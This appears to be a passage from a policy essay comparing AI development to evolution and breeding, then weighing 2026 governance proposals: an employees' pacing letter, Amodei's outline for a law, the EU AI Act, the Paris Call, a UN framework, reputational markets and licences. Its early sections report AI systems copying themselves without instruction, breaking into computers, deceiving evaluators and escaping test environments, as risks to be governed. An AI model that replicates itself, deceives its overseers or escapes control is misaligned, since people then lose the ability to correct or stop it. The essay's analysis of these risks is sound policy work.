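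Breeding may not be safe either. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's own institution, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, any imperfect control of reproduction selects most strongly for escape, as when bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics. For example, suppose one system in a million can evade control, and each round removes 99% of the others but only 10% of the evaders. The ratio of evaders to other systems then grows 90-fold per round, so evaders make up 42% of the survivors after three rounds and more than 98% after four.

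Farmers avoided this problem because the traits they wanted, such as more milk, did not help animals escape. Developers select AI systems for intelligence, which may help a system deceive people. Müller and his co-authors therefore want AI reproduction to stay under complete, central human control.

*The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich's reply to Hendrycks, gives more weight to the people doing the selecting. It accepts that AI systems meet Lewontin's three conditions, but argues that only blind selection tends to produce selfish creatures. Breeders have selected many dogs for gentleness, and a dog that attacks people usually has no more puppies. Boudry and Friederich define a population as domesticated as long as people control its reproduction, and people still decide which AI models to build and release. A domesticated population can still be dangerous, since an army could breed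 AI systems to kill. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that systems that copied themselves and competed without supervision would be dangerous.

A system that understood how people were selecting it might pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich answer that a system would do this to protect itself only if it were already selfish, so the argument is circular. For the process to be Darwinian, deception would also have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it.

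Maarten Boudry repeated the case in May 2026 in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, and then in a commentary on the April paper. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, respond that deception can emerge from training, without evolving, and then help a system acquire the ability to replicate, which would make uncontrolled evolution possible. They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers to do so. They add that people can judge complex systems only by their behaviour, and that testing behaviour may miss rare disasters. If a fault appears once in a million uses, a test of 100,000 uses has a 90% chance of missing it, and a billion uses would produce about a thousand failures.

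Boudry replies in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders judged animals by their outward traits for thousands of years without understanding genetics. He also denies that a language model deceives in the biological sense, because its future spread does not depend on whether the deception succeeds. The breeding comparison is a weaker answer to the point about rare failures. Breeders could learn from their mistakes because a vicious dog harms only a few people, but a fault in a widely used AI system could do far more damage before anyone corrected it.

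The two sides are closer on policy than on theory, because Boudry endorses a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. Rana and Singh (2026) add in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators cannot use the distinction between breeder and ecosystem until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

These writers all discuss the selection of AI systems. The comforting part of Boudry and Friederich's argument doesn't apply to the companies that build them, because nobody breeds AI developers. Investors, customers and governments each decide which companies to support, but they want different things, and none of them controls whether new companies appear. The industry is closer to an ecosystem whose participants can plan than to a breeding programme. A licensing authority that could close companies would make it more like a breeding programme.

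The warning about imperfect control still applies to AI developers. A licensing scheme that caught most careless developers would leave those best at concealment. The difference is that companies can also learn concealment on purpose, so it could spread without any company closing. As in AI systems, the trait being selected for is linked to escape. Investors select for success, and a more successful developer has more money for lawyers and lobbyists and more customers who would object if a regulator closed it.

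Boudry and Friederich draw direct evidence about companies from flying and nuclear power, which became safer in competitive conditions. Pan Am went bankrupt after the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed its poor security and led to costly settlements. But they also credit regulation and better engineering, so it is hard to say how much competition contributed. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry (2025) attributes the safety of nuclear power mainly to public fear of radiation, apart from the technology itself. Airline passengers have a reason to avoid a careless airline because they are on board when a plane crashes. But a business that buys a cheap AI model may bear almost none of the harm if someone uses the same model in an attack. Customers will therefore reward developers more for making products reliable than for preventing disasters that would harm other people.

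Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate than reactors or aircraft, because it has many more uses, and so more ways to fail, and because engineers understand its workings much less well. They argue that neither difference would make AI systems selfish. Even if they are right, both make it easier for a careless developer to pass for a careful one.

### Does competition remove developers that choose restraint?

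Alchian's account only partly supports the objection that deliberate choice doesn't matter because the market would eliminate any developer that chose restraint. A firm needs positive profits to survive, but not the highest possible ones. A developer with revenue of 100 and costs of 80 can spend another 5 on safety and still have a profit of 15.

A developer that exercises restraint may still shrink relative to its rivals. How fast it shrinks depends on how much restraint slows its growth. Suppose two developers start at the same size and the careless one grows by 50% a year.

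| Growth of the careful developer | Its share of the pair's total after ten years |
|---|---|
| 45% a year | 42% |
| 35% a year | 26% |
| 20% a year | 10% |

Restraint would survive for a long time if it put developers at only a small competitive disadvantage, but it would soon become marginal if the disadvantage were large. Published safety frameworks have existed for less than ten years, and companies have revised them every year or two. Developers that abandon restraint are therefore likely to choose to do so well before the market forces them out.

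Anthropic's history fits this pattern. The company has remained at the frontier since its founding in 2021 while presenting itself as more cautious than its rivals, so competition does not quickly remove every developer that spends more on safety. But it gave up its most demanding promise, to stop even if its rivals didn't, before it ever had to act on it. Its survival is evidence that a company can survive moderate restraint, but it doesn't show whether one could survive a long pause.

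Competition can also remove the people who choose restraint while the company survives. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to move to Microsoft, and he was back within five days. The board had said that he was not consistently candid, so the dispute was not simply about safety, but it showed how little power a board has over a company whose employees can leave together. A director who wanted a costly pause would face the same threat, and investors could refuse to fund the next model. Frontier developers are especially dependent on investors because they need new money for each generation of models, often before the last one has earned back its cost.

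The critic's argument is therefore strong when one company takes on a burdensome restraint alone, but weak if the restraint also binds its rivals. Alchian compares the market to a race in which the prize goes to the fastest runner "even if all the competitors loaf". No developer loses its place through a delay that all of them have to accept. Some current legislative proposals rely on this. A developer must also be unable to rewrite the rule when it becomes inconvenient, which excludes the company's own framework and favours a contract or law that only others can change.

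## Which proposals for governing AI developers still have a sound basis?

In 2026, people inside AI companies began asking governments for rules that their employers could not rewrite. None of the main proposals now under discussion depends on developers being related or having a common origin, so the failure of the biological comparison on those points does not weaken them. The proposals differ in how much they rely on developers sharing a common fate, whether they must cover every competitor, and how easily companies can plan around them.

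### The employees' letter

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asks the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development across the industry. One such tool might be a reliable way of checking how much computing each company uses for research. The letter doesn't ask any developer to slow down yet. More than 1,100 employees of frontier developers published it on 28 July, and it now has 1,386 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

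The signatories explain that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The five developers in the earlier example faced the same pressure and all raced, even though a disaster would have hurt them all. The letter therefore doesn't rely on a common fate to restrain anyone. It comes closest to the fourth inference, that reducing what a developer can gain over its rivals reduces harmful competition, because nobody falls behind if everyone slows down together.

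The best argument for the letter is that preparing for a slowdown may take longer than the warning allows. If a reliable way of checking that rivals have slowed down takes two years to build, and governments get only six months' warning that they need it, they would have to start 18 months before the warning. Preparing early is worthwhile even for someone who doubts that a slowdown will be necessary, if the burden of preparing is small compared with the possible harm.

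The letter leaves open who would decide on a slowdown and when. Ilya Sutskever, chief executive of Safe Superintelligence, signed it but commented that pacing works only if it is international and that a bad implementation could make things worse.

Critics object to a slowdown on economic and political grounds. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that roughly 40% of the stock market depends on expectations about AI, so a slowdown could hurt many savers. US companies and officials also fear that slowing down alone would let China take the lead. China has called pacing a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. These objections are to slowing down, not to preparing for it. But a government is more likely to use a tool it already has, so opponents of a slowdown have some reason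 to object to the tools as well.

Four days before the employees' letter, 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, called for wider use of models that institutions can download and modify. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, they argue that learning from and improving existing technologies has driven innovation since the rise of open-source software. A slowdown might conflict with this aim, because nobody can control how fast others improve a model once its weights are public.

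Scott (2026) opposes both letters out of concern about concentrated power, and argues that they lead to the same future despite seeming to contradict each other. The concern is reasonable because a slowdown could protect the companies that are ahead when it begins, and freely available models still run on chips and cloud services that a few large companies sell. People outside those companies would need a say in how the tools work.

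### Amodei's outline for a law

Amodei went further on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines a law with five elements:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or organisations they license test the models. The government can block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
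3. Independent evaluators work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
4. A company waits, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
5. Legislation moderates the speed at which capabilities advance across the industry.

Amodei has long hoped that competition would also spread good practices without a law. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and finds that those companies then take more interest in the practice. This "Race to the Top" resembles the first inference, that competition will produce restraint without anyone imposing it, but companies copy the practice instead of inheriting it. The approach works only for practices that recruits, customers or the press reward. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*,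 objects that Anthropic's attempt to lead by example also pushes its rivals to race towards superintelligence.

Amodei himself doesn't think setting an example is enough. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports his warning that a single company breaking ranks could endanger the public. His warning is close to the fifth inference, that the authority must cover every competitor, but it doesn't depend on developers being like cancer, because one company could cause a disaster however carefully the others behave.

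Outside testing and embedded evaluators don't depend on kinship or a common fate, because the evaluators don't compete with the company. US bank regulators have long stationed examiners inside the largest banks, but those examiners missed much of the risk that built up before the 2008 financial crisis. Access alone therefore does not guarantee that evaluators will recognise a danger or that anyone will act on their findings.

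The waiting period has a less obvious effect. Suppose developer A finishes a model that doubles the speed of its research, and developer B finishes an equally good one three months later. The table shows how much research each has done five months after A finishes, measured in months of work at the old speed.

| | A's research | B's research | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No waiting period | 5 × 2 = 10 | 3 + 2 × 2 = 7 | 3 |
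| Each waits two months | 2 + 3 × 2 = 8 | 5 | 3 |

The wait slows both developers but leaves A's lead unchanged, so each has as much reason as before to finish first. It does remove one reason to skip safety tests, a dangerous practice to which the fourth inference applies. Tests that take up to two months no longer delay A's research, because A could not have used the model for research during that time anyway.

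A waiting period by itself would delay superintelligence only briefly. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay it by about four months. The delay is longer than 60 days because each successive model has to wait, but it stays short because research continues during each wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, which would mean a delay of 37 days if it applied throughout. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and neither wait would provide close to that much time. His outline would let an agency lengthen the wait substantially.

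Developers could also avoid the rule, which covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", by splitting one large improvement into several small ones. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and even that assumes the rule covers every small improvement.

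Some critics think the whole outline is too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström thinks Amodei's plan amounts to slowing to 85 when the driver needs to stop. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. He believes making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China.

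Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, because he thinks AI has great benefits and authoritarian states must not build it first. He would instead combine domestic rules with strict controls on chip exports to China. Supporters and opponents of a pause disagree about how long safety research will take and whether China would accept a deal, and biology is irrelevant to both questions.

### Is the outline regulatory capture?

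David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, thinks the outline is too strict. He calls it "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to serve its own interests. He argues that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of such rules, especially if they sell a single family of models, but that the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

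The arithmetic supports him if the law covers small companies. If assessments and audits cost $20 million a year, they would take 0.1% of the revenue of a developer that earns $20 billion, but 40% of the revenue of a start-up that earns $50 million.

Amodei's outline, however, is about frontier models. A law could exempt any company that spends less than, say, $500 million on training, so few start-ups would pay anything. Such an exemption has two drawbacks. A start-up would face the full burden just as it became large enough to challenge the leaders. And some small models are dangerous, as VandeHei and Allen point out, particularly those that users can download and strip of their safeguards.

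Two of Amodei's other positions fit poorly with the charge of capture. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and companies to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause even if they followed the rules. A company looking for protection would normally ask for a single national standard and a liability shield.

But capture can happen without bad intentions, because regulators will learn about frontier models mainly from the companies that build them and may design tests that suit those companies' methods. Congress could reduce both problems by funding the tests through a levy proportional to revenue and by hiring testers who have not worked for the leading developers. Sacks's objection is therefore a good reason to design the law carefully, but not a decisive reason to reject it.

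### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The EU already has binding rules similar to parts of Amodei's outline. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required anyone who offers a general-purpose model (one that can perform a wide range of tasks) to keep technical documentation, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy, among other things.

The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must also evaluate it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission has been able to enforce all these duties since August 2026, although models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The recent postponement of the Act's rules for high-risk systems does not change these dates.

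The rules don't require developers to share a common fate, because they rely on developers wanting to sell in Europe. They are weaker than Amodei's outline because developers largely evaluate their own models and no rule makes them wait before using a new model for research. A company could also stop training just below 10²⁵ operations to stay under the threshold, then improve the model by other means. The Act allows for this by letting the Commission classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk.

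The main objection to the EU AI Act's rules has been that they hold back innovation. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the code of practice that explains how developers can comply. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty, went beyond the Act and would slow the development of frontier AI in Europe. The same month, the heads of more than 40 European companies asked the EU to suspend parts of the Act for two years. The concern about uncertainty was reasonable, since the code appeared only weeks before developers' duties began. The Commission has had enforcement powers for just four months, so there is little evidence yet on whether the rules reduce innovation or make models safer.

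### The Paris Call and a global framework

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which governments and companies signed on 9 November 2026, has wider aims than the EU's rules but no penalties. The text in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) contains three commitments:

- The signatories will build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and publish findings that are not sensitive.
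- They accept responsibility according to their role. Developers promise to disclose known risks, to be able to shut down models within their control, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".
- They will share information about serious incidents, and governments will offer whistleblowers confidential channels.

The Dutch government lists nine countries and nine companies as signatories of the declaration, including France, the United Kingdom, Japan, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted six countries and ten companies a day after the meeting. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary took part in the discussions. The declaration sets no common limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacks enforcement power.

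The Paris Call resembles the third inference, that rivals can police one another, and has the same weakness. Without penalties, a developer will keep an expensive promise only if it benefits enough from doing so, which requires something close to a common fate. Developers also promise to follow safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, but this promise adds little in countries with few such standards.

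Sharing information about incidents has a better basis. If one developer discovers that its agents can escape a test environment, the others can check their own systems within days. Each company benefits from other companies' reports but would rather not disclose its own embarrassing incidents, so voluntary reporting will probably be incomplete. A government could make reporting compulsory without asking any developer to slow down.

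On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, November). His proposal comes closest to the fifth inference. It has a sound basis because developers in one country can harm people in another, who can't vote in the first and may have no court to turn to. The framework doesn't need every country to join at the start, because an agreement among the few countries where frontier developers train their models would cover most of the danger.

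A year is very little time for this. US President Eisenhower proposed the International Atomic Energy Agency in December 1953, and it came into existence in July 1957. Smaller measures can happen faster. Amodei notes that the White House has already taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

A global authority would also concentrate power. If it approved dangerous practices or favoured certain companies, nobody could move outside its jurisdiction. Rönn wants global governance but shares this concern, and looks for a decentralised system that is "tyranny-free".

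### Reputational markets

Rönn proposes a variant of prediction markets. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, for example, $1 if a certain event happens, so a price of 20 cents suggests a probability of about 20%. Rönn would use such forecasts to score companies on their likely effects, and expects suppliers and investors to avoid companies with low scores.

Policing by suppliers and investors is another version of the third inference, but it has an advantage over policing among rivals because suppliers and investors have power over a developer and don't compete with it for customers. Large pension funds also come close to sharing a common fate with the whole economy, because they own shares in thousands of companies. Suppose a fund owns 0.1% of every listed company. If a developer makes an extra $10 billion by taking a risk that costs the other companies $50 billion,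 the fund gains $10 million and loses $50 million. The fund therefore has a financial reason to restrain the developer, but only from causing harm that reduces the value of the fund's shares.

The market would work worst for the greatest dangers. A trader who correctly estimates a 2% chance of disaster within ten years must tie up money for a decade and will probably receive nothing. If the disaster is bad enough, nobody will be able to collect. Forecasts of frequent events, such as security breaches or failed audits, would be more reliable because traders could learn from their mistakes. A developer might also buy contracts to improve its own score, which would be cheap if few people traded them.

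People may also approve of a safe company without rewarding it. Rönn cites a 2016 study in *Science* in which most people agreed that self-driving cars should protect everyone, including pedestrians, even if that put the passengers at risk, but were three times less likely to buy such a car. Scores could give insurers and regulators useful information, but they are too weak to restrain a developer on their own.

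### Licences for training

The sixth inference is that controlling who may "reproduce" protects the whole. Many animals set their reproductive cells apart early in life, so a harmful mutation in any other cell dies with the body. A licensing system would similarly allow only approved companies to train the most powerful models. The biology doesn't support licensing, because a body's other cells lose nothing by giving up reproduction when the reproductive cells carry the same genes, whereas a company without a licence gets no share of the licensed companies' earnings. The case has to rest on the same grounds as the certification of aircraft and nuclear reactors, which are that an accident could kill people who never accepted the risk, the company might be unable to pay for the damage, and an inspection beforehand might prevent the accident. Frontier AI clearly meets the first two conditions,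 and a large training run uses too many chips to hide easily. It is less clear that inspections would prevent accidents, because nobody can yet reliably predict before training what a model will be able to do. Lifland expects contested decisions for this reason, but would still rather give the government power to block training than trust companies to judge their own risks. A licence would go further than the blocking power in Amodei's outline, because the developer would have to show that its plans were safe enough, instead of the government having to show that they were not. Licensing is justified for the few largest training runs, provided that the criteria are public and a court can review refusals, but not for AI development in general, where it would mostly protect existing companies from new ones.

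### What each proposal needs

In the table, closed membership means that the proposal must cover every competitor that matters and prevent any of them from leaving. The column on unplanned behaviour shows whether a proposal would become less effective if companies deliberately worked around it.

| Proposal | Common fate | Closed membership | Unplanned behaviour | Main support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
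| *Pacing the Frontier* | Not needed | Needed among frontier developers once a slowdown starts | Not needed | Preparation takes longer than the likely warning |
| Outside testing and embedded evaluators | Not needed | Not needed | Partly, since companies can hide problems | Inspection in other industries |
| Waiting period | Not needed | Partly, since outsiders could catch up | Partly, since companies can split improvements | It makes time for tests |
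| EU AI Act | Not needed | Not needed | Partly, since companies can stay below the threshold | The value of the European market |
| Paris Call | Needed for costly promises | Partly | Not needed | Companies can learn from one another's incidents |
| UN framework | Partly, among governments | Needed among countries with frontier developers | Not needed | Harm crosses borders |
| Reputational markets | Partly, among investors | Not needed | Partly, since companies can manipulate scores | The power of suppliers and investors |
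| Licences for the largest training runs | Not needed | Partly, since companies can train abroad | Partly, since companies can conceal training | Grave harm to people outside the company |

Outside testing requires little, but in the United States it still needs a law. VandeHei and Allen note that no law had followed by early December, eleven weeks after Amodei first called for a slowdown. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass, and that Republicans are unlikely to provide enough votes to override a veto.

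States can act in the meantime. The lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on developers to work together to prevent a catastrophe, in a statement that the New York State Assembly (2026) published in September. The sponsors could not compel developers to do so, but a state can require testing for models sold within its borders, and few developers would give up the California and New York markets.
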